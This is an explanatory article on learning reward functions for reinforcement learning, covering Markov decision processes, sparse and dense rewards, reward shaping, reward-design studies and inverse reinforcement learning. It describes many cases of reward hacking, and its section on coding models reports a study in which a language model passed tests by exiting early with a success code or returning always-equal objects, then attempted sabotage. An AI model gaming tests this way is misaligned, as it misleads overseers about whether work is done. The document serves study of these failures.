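# Learning reward functions for deep reinforcement learning from demonstrations, preferences and language

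## What a reward function is and what it means to learn one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and training changes the agent's behaviour to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. Board games and benchmark problems come with a reward function, but in most practical tasks somebody has to supply one, and writing it by hand is hard. In reward learning, researchers try instead to infer the function from people doing the task, from their judgments of attempts at it, or from a description of it in words. The field has grown quickly in robotics, where *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods that use large pretrained networks.

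### The decision process

One task in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is for a robot arm at a table to open a closed drawer when instructed. The arm has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, and a single fixed camera views the scene. At each time step $t$, the state $s_t$ includes everything that affects what can happen next, including the joint angles, the gripper's position and how far the drawer has slid out. The agent controlling the arm then takes an action $a_t$, which in this setup is seven numbers, of which three shift the gripper, three turn it and one opens or closes it. The scene moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, and the agent receives a reward $r_t = R(s_t,a_t)$.

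Together with a distribution over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$, these pieces make up a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of the field. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the arm got there. (A camera image hides part of the state, for instance a handle behind the gripper. Strictly, then, a real arm works from observations, though it is common to write $s$ for either.)

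The rule by which the arm picks its next action is its policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. One run of the policy produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)$. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted, and the value of a policy is the return it earns on average:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t,\qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[G(\tau)\big].$$

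A state $s$ also has a value, $v^{\pi}(s)$, which is the average return from $s$ onward under $\pi$. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest $J$.

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far ahead the agent looks. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that the horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so $\gamma=0.99$ means about 100. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 for an open drawer counts for 0.61 if it arrives at step 50 and 0.37 at step 100, so the agent gets a higher discounted return by opening the drawer sooner.

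In a very small problem, a table with one row per state can hold the policy and the values. A table won't work for camera images, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has $256^{10{,}000}$ possible versions, and the arm's camera will almost never record the same one twice. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that takes in the image and outputs an action or a value. What the arm learns with the drawer in one place can then carry over when the drawer is a few centimetres to the left. A network can represent the reward function in the same way.

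### Sparse and dense rewards

The simplest reward for the drawer is 1 if it ends up open and 0 otherwise. *Support2Sim* (2026), which trains robot policies under several reward schemes, has the formula

$$r_t=\mathbf{1}[t=T]\;\mathbf{1}[\text{success}(s_T)],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not, and $T$ is the last step. This is a sparse reward: almost every step earns nothing. Such rewards are easy to write and stay close to what the designer wants.

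They are also slow to learn from, and *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) gives two reasons. The agent takes longer to find any reward, and then needs more repetitions to work out which of its many actions earned it. Suppose opening the drawer took twenty right decisions in a row, and an untrained arm made each with probability one third. It would succeed about once in 3.5 billion attempts. Until the first success, every attempt earns zero reward, so training can't favour one action over another, and the search amounts to a random walk, as *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) points out.

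In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), a robot had to stack three blocks and got a reward only when all of them were in place. Reinforcement learning succeeded 0% of the time without demonstrations and 99% with them. When Shi and colleagues tried a pick-and-place task without first training the policy to imitate, the success rate was still near zero after several million steps, even though the reward included 0.2 for a successful grasp.

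A dense reward gives credit for progress along the way. For the simulated version of their drawer, Shi and colleagues wrote

$$r = \big(1-\tanh(5d)\big) + 2f,$$

where $d$ is the distance from gripper to handle and $f$ is the fraction by which the drawer is open. With $d$ in metres, a gripper 20 cm from the handle earns about 0.24 per step and one 5 cm away about 0.76. Once the drawer starts to move, the first term stays fixed so that the two do not pull against each other, and at roughly 90% open the arm collects 5.0 for success. Under this formula even a random twitch towards the handle earns more than a twitch away from it.

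A dense reward can also be added to a sparse one. In *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Asayesh, Darani and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to open one particular drawer, with zero reward for opening the wrong one. They added a small reward for moving the gripper where a policy copied from ten demonstrations would have moved it. With this and some pretraining, the arm converged in about 7,000 steps, compared with roughly 12,000 for the comparison methods. They scaled the added reward so that its total over a failed attempt was always less than the reward for success.

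Sparse rewards can slow training without making the final policy worse. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation with either dense or sparse rewards. Training was slower with sparse rewards but reached the same performance. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vasan, Wang and colleagues gave the agent −1 per step until it reached the goal. The resulting policies could outperform those trained on dense rewards, even when scored by the dense rewards. For this to work, the untrained policy has to reach the goal occasionally by chance, and how often it did so was a good early predictor of whether learning would succeed.

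Dense rewards also take effort to write. The drawer reward in *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) has separate conditions for grabbing the wrong handle, letting the handle slip, releasing it too early, leaving the area in front of the drawer and pulling too fast. Most such terms also need exact positions, which a simulator can provide, but a robot in a real kitchen has only camera images. Some goals have no obvious measurement. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of cleanliness, which, unlike the distance to an object, can't be calculated from positions.

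### Fitting a reward, then training on it

Reward learning replaces the hand-written $R$ with a reward model $R_\theta$, usually a network whose weights $\theta$ come from data. The work has two stages, which Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe as extracting a reward from feedback and then running a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on it. If $D$ stands for the human evidence, a common form is

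$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\;p(D\mid R_\theta),\qquad \hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_{\hat\theta}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The first stage searches for the reward that makes the evidence most probable. Computing that probability requires a model of the person, which is an assumption about how someone who cares about $R$ would act or choose. The second stage is ordinary reinforcement learning with the fitted reward in place of a hand-written one. Some methods alternate between the two stages, and some use a pretrained network as the reward model without any fitting, but they all still separate obtaining a reward from optimizing it.

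Why bother with a reward, if people can simply show the robot what to do? Behavioural cloning takes that shorter route. It treats recorded demonstrations as a supervised-learning problem and picks the policy that makes the demonstrators' actions most probable:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\log\pi\big(a_t^{(i)}\mid s_t^{(i)}\big),$$

where $i$ runs over the demonstrations. This needs no reward and no trial and error. Its best-known weakness is compounding error. A small slip takes the arm into a state that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to slip again. ALVINN, a network of the late 1980s that learned to drive a van from human driving, already showed the problem: people rarely stray from the road, so the recordings contained hardly any examples of steering back.

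A deeper limitation of imitation, as Asayesh and colleagues observe, is that it optimises agreement with the demonstrated actions rather than success at the task. Cloning provides no measure for comparing the policy's own attempts, so the policy cannot improve with practice. A reward provides that measure, even for behaviour nobody demonstrated, so the agent can practise recovering from its own mistakes and can end up better than the person who taught it. A reward defined on the drawer rather than the arm's joints could in principle also work for a different arm, for which the recorded joint movements would be useless. Rewards can also be used to rank or filter attempts when no training follows.

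A drawer-opening experiment by Shi and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much difference a reward can make. A pretrained robot policy that imitated 20 real demonstrations opened the real drawer in 0% of trials. Adding simulated demonstrations raised this to 10%, and reinforcement learning in simulation raised it to 65%. In case the simulated demonstrations were simply poor, the team also had the policy imitate recordings from a policy already trained by reinforcement learning, and it succeeded in 20% of trials. The samples are small, with 20 trials for each of the three main conditions. The reward was also hand-written, so the result supports using a reward but doesn't show the benefit of learning one.

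Asayesh and colleagues report a similar gap on a task where a robot inserts an object into a slot. Their demonstrators worked only with a stationary slot. When the slot rotated, the cloned policy succeeded 10% of the time and the policy trained with a reward succeeded 90% of the time. Both teams still used imitation to get started, which is sensible because sparse rewards are hard to learn from without it.

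### What people can provide

The evidence for the first stage comes in three main kinds, and they make different demands on the person.

Demonstrations contain the most detail but take the most work, because someone has to be able to do the task, often through an awkward interface. Shi and colleagues steered their robot arm with a 3D mouse and estimated that 200 real drawer demonstrations take about two working days.

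Comparing attempts takes less skill than demonstrating the task. The person watches two attempts and picks the better one, so someone who could never steer the robot arm can still see which attempt opened the drawer further. A formula such as the Bradley-Terry model then turns many such choices into scores. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that comparing alternatives is usually more reliable than giving each an absolute score. But each choice between two attempts provides at most one bit of information, so the method needs many of them.

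A written instruction takes only a few seconds to write, but it omits many physical details. "Open the drawer" doesn't specify how far or how hard to pull, or what to do about the cup standing on top. Zhang and colleagues note that language tends to underspecify such details as tasks get longer. In practice, a large network pretrained on images and text fills in what is missing, and the person who wrote the instruction has little control over how.

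### True reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

The true reward is the function that captures what the designer wants. Usually nobody can write it down, although in experiments researchers often use a benchmark's built-in reward as the true reward and hide it from the agent. The proxy reward is the function the agent trains on, whether a person wrote it or a network learned it. Misspecification is a mismatch between the two. It can also mean a mismatch between the assumed and the real human in the first stage. For example, if a demonstrator moves slowly because the 3D mouse is hard to use, but researchers model every movement as deliberate, the fitted reward will favour slowness.

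Reward hacking is behaviour that scores high on the proxy without achieving what the designer wanted. The dense drawer formula could encourage it if the episode ended as soon as the drawer counted as open and the fixed reaching term were 1. An arm that held the drawer at 89% open would then collect about 2.8 per step, so two steps would earn more than the 5.0 for finishing. The best policy would keep the drawer just short of counting as open. Shi and colleagues do not report this behaviour, and continuing the success reward for the rest of the episode would close the loophole. For the opposite task, closing the drawer, they rewarded the change in openness at each step and subtracted a small time penalty, so an arm that stands still loses reward.

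Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made part of this precise. Write $J_1$ and $J_2$ for the value of a policy under the true and the proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi'),$$

so that a step up on the proxy can be a step down in truth. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen happens to be safe: it fails to notice some improvements, but it never prefers a worse outcome.

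Safe proxies of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Almost every proxy is therefore hackable, which makes the definition a poor guide to which ones will cause trouble. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise objects that hackability does not determine whether the resulting policy is good or bad. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test. It starts with a proxy that agrees reasonably well with the true reward on the behaviour of an existing policy, and defines hacking as optimising that proxy with the result that the true reward is lower than the existing policy achieved.

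That test also shows why a reward model can look fine after the first stage and fail in the second. Its accuracy is measured only on the recorded behaviour. Training then moves the policy towards whatever the model scores highly, including states that no person demonstrated, compared or described, and a wrong score there influences the policy as much as a correct one.

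## Hand-written rewards and how agents have gamed them since 1998

The drawer loophole above was a calculation on paper, but agents have found loopholes in training since at least 1998, often in rewards that seemed sensible to their designers.

### The bicycle, the boat and the brick

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. They wrote that the reward function "actually rewarded" this circling (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides).

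A simpler version shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose each step closer to the goal pays 1, each step back pays 0, arriving pays a further 10, and $\gamma=0.99$. An agent that steps forward and back for ever collects

$$1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}\approx 50.$$

When the agent is one step from the goal, finishing gives a return of 11 and turning back to shuttle gives 49.7, so the best policy never reaches the goal. For finishing to be worthwhile, the goal reward would have to be about 49, or about 499 at $\gamma=0.999$.

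*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing well. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

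For the third case, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. With a reward for stacking alone it learned nothing, so they added rewards for the earlier stages:

| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers move towards the first brick | rises from 0 to 0.125 |
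| Fingers are around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Held brick moves towards the second brick | rises from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks are stacked | 1.00 |

While the team was designing these components, the arm learned to flip the brick instead of lifting it. The grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, which presumably rose high enough when the brick tipped over. At another stage, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Under the values in the table, a stacked brick earns a higher reward than a held one, so holding on is not the best policy, but an agent that learns by small changes can get stuck doing it.

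With the finished reward, the best policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. Popov and colleagues also found that the agent could learn from the stacking reward alone, without the intermediate rewards, when they started each attempt at some point in a successful run by an already trained controller.

### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide an agent towards a goal is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some of its well-known bugs to the form of the added reward, and gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, for example minus the distance to the goal. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

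$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over a run of $T$ steps the discounted bonuses telescope:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The bonuses add each intermediate state's potential when the agent arrives and subtract it when the agent leaves. Without discounting, a loop starts and ends at the same potential, so its bonuses sum to zero. With discounting, the first term on the right approaches zero over a long run if the potential is bounded, so the sum depends only on the starting state. If an episode can end early, the designer has to set the final state's potential to zero for the sum to depend only on the starting state.

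Suppose the shuttling agent is now ten steps from the goal and $\Phi$ is minus the distance. A step closer gives a bonus of $0.99\times(-9)+10=1.09$, and the step back gives $0.99\times(-10)+9=-0.90$. Shuttling forever is worth exactly 10 in bonuses. Walking straight to the goal is worth the same 10 plus the goal reward, which is worth 9.1 after discounting, so the agent does better by finishing.

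The same holds for every policy and every environment. Klassen uses the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the value of the state it leads to, to show that the bonus lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. The best action therefore stays the best. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* adds that any other change, apart from rescaling the reward, can produce a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

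A good potential estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from each state. In one of the paper's test grids, where every step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, the estimate was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several algorithms the bonus has the same effect as using $\Phi$ as the agent's initial value estimates, so it can speed up learning without changing the task.

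Because potential-based shaping guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, it can't correct an original reward that is wrong. DeepMind (2020) describes the boat's targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. On that reading, a potential would fix the problem only if there were an underlying reward for finishing the race, but OpenAI's agent was training on the score alone. The method also hasn't become standard practice. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler bonuses without that guarantee.

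### How practitioners write rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten closely, usually with their authors' help. At least 13 of the 19 used shaping, rewarding behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Eight of those 13 were among the ten examined closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

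As a simple test, the team then compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten reward functions gave enough information to compute both returns, and seven of those nine scored the crashing car higher.

Passing this test doesn't make a reward safe either. Suppose arriving pays 100, half a journey pays 50, a crash costs 100 and staying parked pays 0. The crash is now worth −50, which is correctly worse than parking. But if the car arrives with probability $p$, driving is worth

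$$100p-50(1-p)=150p-50,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ exceeds one third. This reward favours driving even if almost two trips in three end in a crash. To tolerate only one crash per million kilometres on 10 km trips, the penalty would have to be about 10 million.

Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published rewards. Even the strictest allowed a crash rate 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, to which they say real-world standards should not apply. With a realistic crash penalty, an agent that still drives badly would correctly learn to stay parked, which is an obvious reason to use a smaller one. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can begin training with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

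All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at the result and adjusted the numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

In a study of what goes wrong when people write rewards by hand, 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants chose an algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

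Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed at the task in at least some layouts. Most of the rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The ranking is understandable, but the agent maximises total reward, and with these numbers the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step while hungry. Overall, 83% of participants rated states in this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

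Tuning rewards by trial and error also made them depend on the algorithm used. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with some standard algorithm. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, once with $\gamma=0.99$ and once with $\gamma=0.8$. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. So a published reward may work badly for a team that uses a different algorithm or $\gamma$, even if it was tested honestly.

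Most participants were students and they worked on a single toy problem, so the percentages may not carry over to professional teams. Still, the toy problem should have made reward design easier. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, yet 97% of participants added shaping.

### More capable agents

A flawed reward can appear to work if the agent is too weak to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards in four simulations: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity in too small an area. They trained agents with networks of different sizes on each proxy, in some cases varying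 the size by a factor of 10,000, and scored the agents on the true reward.

In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it dropped suddenly at some size, a change the authors call a phase transition.

One of the sudden drops came in a simulation of cars joining a motorway. The true reward was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars they controlled into the traffic, slowing the others slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. Stopping can produce a higher average speed than merging, even though the stopped car never finishes its commute. In a hypothetical case where ten cars drive at 30 metres per second and an eleventh stands still, the average is 27.3. If the eleventh merges and everyone slows to 25, the average is 25.

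Trends from smaller networks would not have predicted this switch. Checking whether the two rewards usually agree would not have predicted it either, because hacking also occurred where proxy and true reward were strongly correlated across runs, though in the motorway case the correlation was negative. Pan and colleagues tried to catch bad policies by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted policy, but every detector they report did poorly on at least one task.

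Greater capability did not always hurt. In the Atari game, the researchers rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better and scored higher on both rewards, although some agents exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level. The researchers deliberately built the proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewards fail. Still, the results show that a reward tested on a weak agent may need testing again on a stronger one.

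### Why unhackable proxies are so rare

In the cleaning example from Skalse and colleagues, the proxy that omits only the kitchen is safe only if cleaning each room is all or nothing.

If the robot can toss a coin, it can follow policy A, which always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, for a true value of 1.5 and a proxy value of 0.5. Policy B cleans only the attic, so its true and proxy values are both 1. The pair of rewards is hackable after all, because A has a higher true value than B but a lower proxy value.

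The general argument works the same way. Suppose the two rewards agree on a best and a worst policy, and let the agent follow the best one with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the value of this mixture rises steadily under both rewards. Any other policy $\pi$ therefore has the same value as the mixture at some $\lambda=\alpha$ under the true reward and at some $\lambda=\beta$ under the proxy. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture with $\lambda$ halfway between them is better than $\pi$ under one reward and worse under the other. The two rewards are therefore unhackable only if $\alpha=\beta$ for every policy, which means they rank all policies identically.

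This version requires policies that can toss the coin once and remember the result. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion for policies without memory, using the fact that a policy's value is linear in how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The conclusion still holds if we consider only policies close to the proxy's optimum, or only nearly deterministic ones. With a finite list of policies, safe proxies that are not equivalent to the true reward always exist, but they must be chosen carefully. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each is safe. If the last is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning the third alone, even though the third is worth more than the first two together.

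Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are also "almost certainly hackable", and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before release. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair as hackable if some brilliant behaviour, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change, earns a low proxy reward, even though training would be very unlikely to find it. *Correlated Proxies* avoids this with a looser test that uses an existing policy as its baseline. The looser test also makes it possible to prove that some rewards are not hackable, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does for its repaired rewards.

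### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers can't be expected to write a correct reward, the agent could stop taking it literally, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes. In the paper's example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt paths to grass, and tests it on maps with only those kinds of ground. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't cover, and drives straight through it.

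In their model, each trajectory $\xi$ has features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of grass cells crossed, and its reward is a weighted sum $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. The designer has true weights $w^*$ in mind but writes down proxy weights $\tilde w$. The model assumes that she tends to write weights that work well in the training environment $\tilde M$:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\!\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\big]\Big),$$

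where $\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)$ is the behaviour that the written reward produces there, and $\beta$ says how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives a probability for each possible $w^*$, given what she wrote.

The training map has no lava, so a true reward with a lava weight of 0 and one with a lava weight of −100 explain her choice equally well. If the robot thought the two equally likely beforehand, it still does. A shortcut across one lava cell that saves three steps, each with a reward of −1, is then worth $3-50=-47$ on average. The robot also plans cautiously, giving extra importance to the bad possibilities, so it goes around the lava.

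They also tested a form of reward hacking. In training, two sensors always gave matching readings of where the target was, and the proxy reward put weight on only one of them. In the test, some cells registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that treated the proxy as the true reward went to those cells, while one using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors detected.

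The method depends on the designer's reward being roughly right for the training environment. Booth and colleagues see support for it in their finding that many rewards worked in some layouts and not in others. The participant whose agent drank forever is a harder case, because if a reward fails in the setting it was written for, the goal inferred from it will be wrong. A robot that uses the method to avoid whatever its designer didn't consider will also avoid harmless novelties.

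### Tests as rewards for coding models

Language models that learn to write code by reinforcement learning often train on a hand-written reward too. A program runs a set of tests on the model's code and gives the reward if they pass. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied how a model games such tests in coding environments that Anthropic had used for real training. One trick was to end the program with the exit code for success before any test had run. Another was to return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

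The researchers had first told the model about such tricks, through extra training documents or instructions, so the experiment does not measure how often a model would discover them unaided. Once training rewarded the tricks, the model used them and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage code in a separate task.

The flaw in these rewards was in how the program measured success, as with the reference point on Popov's brick. Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because the rewards had no badly designed bonus for progress.

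## Inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour, 1998–2008

People who can't write a correct reward for a task can often do the task well. Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they could drive competently but doubted they could specify a reward for "driving well". *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) turned this into a research problem, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates the task as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given a record of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, a record of what it sensed and a model of its environment.

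### Which rewards explain a policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began with the easiest case: a small decision process in which the expert's action in every state is known. Write the reward as a vector $R$ with one entry per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows the expert's policy, and $P_a$ the table when it takes action $a$ everywhere. The value of each state under the expert's policy is its own reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, so

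$$v=R+\gamma P_\pi v\quad\Longrightarrow\quad v=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R.$$

The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to more valuable next states. That means $P_\pi v\ge P_a v$ in every state, or

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

Each state and each alternative action contributes one linear inequality on the rewards.

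A small grid in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows what such an inequality looks like. The cells come in two kinds, worth $w_0$ and $w_1$. A demonstrator takes a route through five cells of the first kind, although a shortcut through one cell of the second kind would have needed only three cells in all. If the detour was the better choice, then

$$w_0(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4)\;\ge\;w_0+\gamma w_1+\gamma^2w_0,$$

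which at $\gamma=0.9$ simplifies to $w_1\le 2.54\,w_0$. So if an ordinary cell costs 1, the avoided cell costs at least 2.54. It could just as well cost 3 or 3,000.

The inequality also holds if both kinds of cell are worth nothing. This is true in general: when $R=0$, every state has value zero, no action is better than any other, and whatever the expert did was optimal. The same goes for any reward that is equal in all states. (A later section covers how much ambiguity remains once these trivial answers are gone.)

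To pick one reward from the many that fit, Ng and Russell added two preferences. The reward should make the expert's action better than the next-best action by as wide a margin as possible, and it should be zero in most states:

$$\max_R\;\sum_s\Big[(P_\pi v)_s-\max_{a\neq\pi(s)}(P_a v)_s\Big]-\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|,$$

subject to the optimality condition and to $|R(s)|\le R_{\max}$. Without that limit, doubling the reward would double the objective, and there would be no best answer. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The setting of $\lambda$ matters, because above a certain value the best answer is once again $R=0$, as Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*.

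Zhu and colleagues also tried the program on a grid of 16 by 16 cells. They supplied the complete optimal policy, and the program took 1.65 seconds to find a reward with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one (1 is a perfect match up to scale, and a random reward scores about 0). The best policy under the recovered reward matched the expert's in 94% of cells. In the other cells, the two policies' actions are presumably tied, since the constraints make the expert's action optimal everywhere.

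If a real demonstrator pursues one subgoal and then another, there may be no useful reward that makes every recorded choice optimal, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the program is then likely to return zero. Ng and Russell say that the preference for wide margins is only a heuristic. A real driver's second-best action need not be much worse than the best.

### Matching the expert without finding the reward

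Abbeel and Ng found a way to get a good policy without settling which reward is the true one. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$. For a car, the features might record which lane it is in and whether it has just hit something. Because the reward is linear, the weights can come outside the average in the value of a policy:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,w^\top\phi(s_t)\Big]=w^\top\mu(\pi),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big].$$

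The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the policy's feature expectations, for example the discounted time it spends in the right lane. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return whatever the weights are. If they are merely close, the returns are close too. With the true weights $w^*$ scaled to a length of at most 1,

$$\big|w^{*\top}\mu(\tilde\pi)-w^{*\top}\mu_E\big|\;\le\;\|w^*\|\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|\;\le\;\epsilon$$

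whenever the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert's feature expectations $\mu_E$. The learner can therefore have the wrong weights and still do nearly as well as the expert on the right ones.

The algorithm looks for such a policy in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
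3. If that margin is at most $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, estimate its feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights in step 2 as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far. Step 4 then searches for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert's. On this reading, the "reward" is a tool for finding differences and need not be anything the expert cares about.

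The loop produces a collection of policies. A person can inspect them and pick one, or the policies can be mixed by drawing one at random at the start of each run. Suppose an expert spends 60% of the time in the right lane and 40% in the left, and these are the only features. Whenever one lane has the higher weight, the best policy never leaves it. A mixture can still match the expert's averages by driving entirely in the right lane on 60% of runs and entirely in the left on the other 40%. It also matches the expert's return if the expert cares only about these two features, but no single run looks like the expert's driving.

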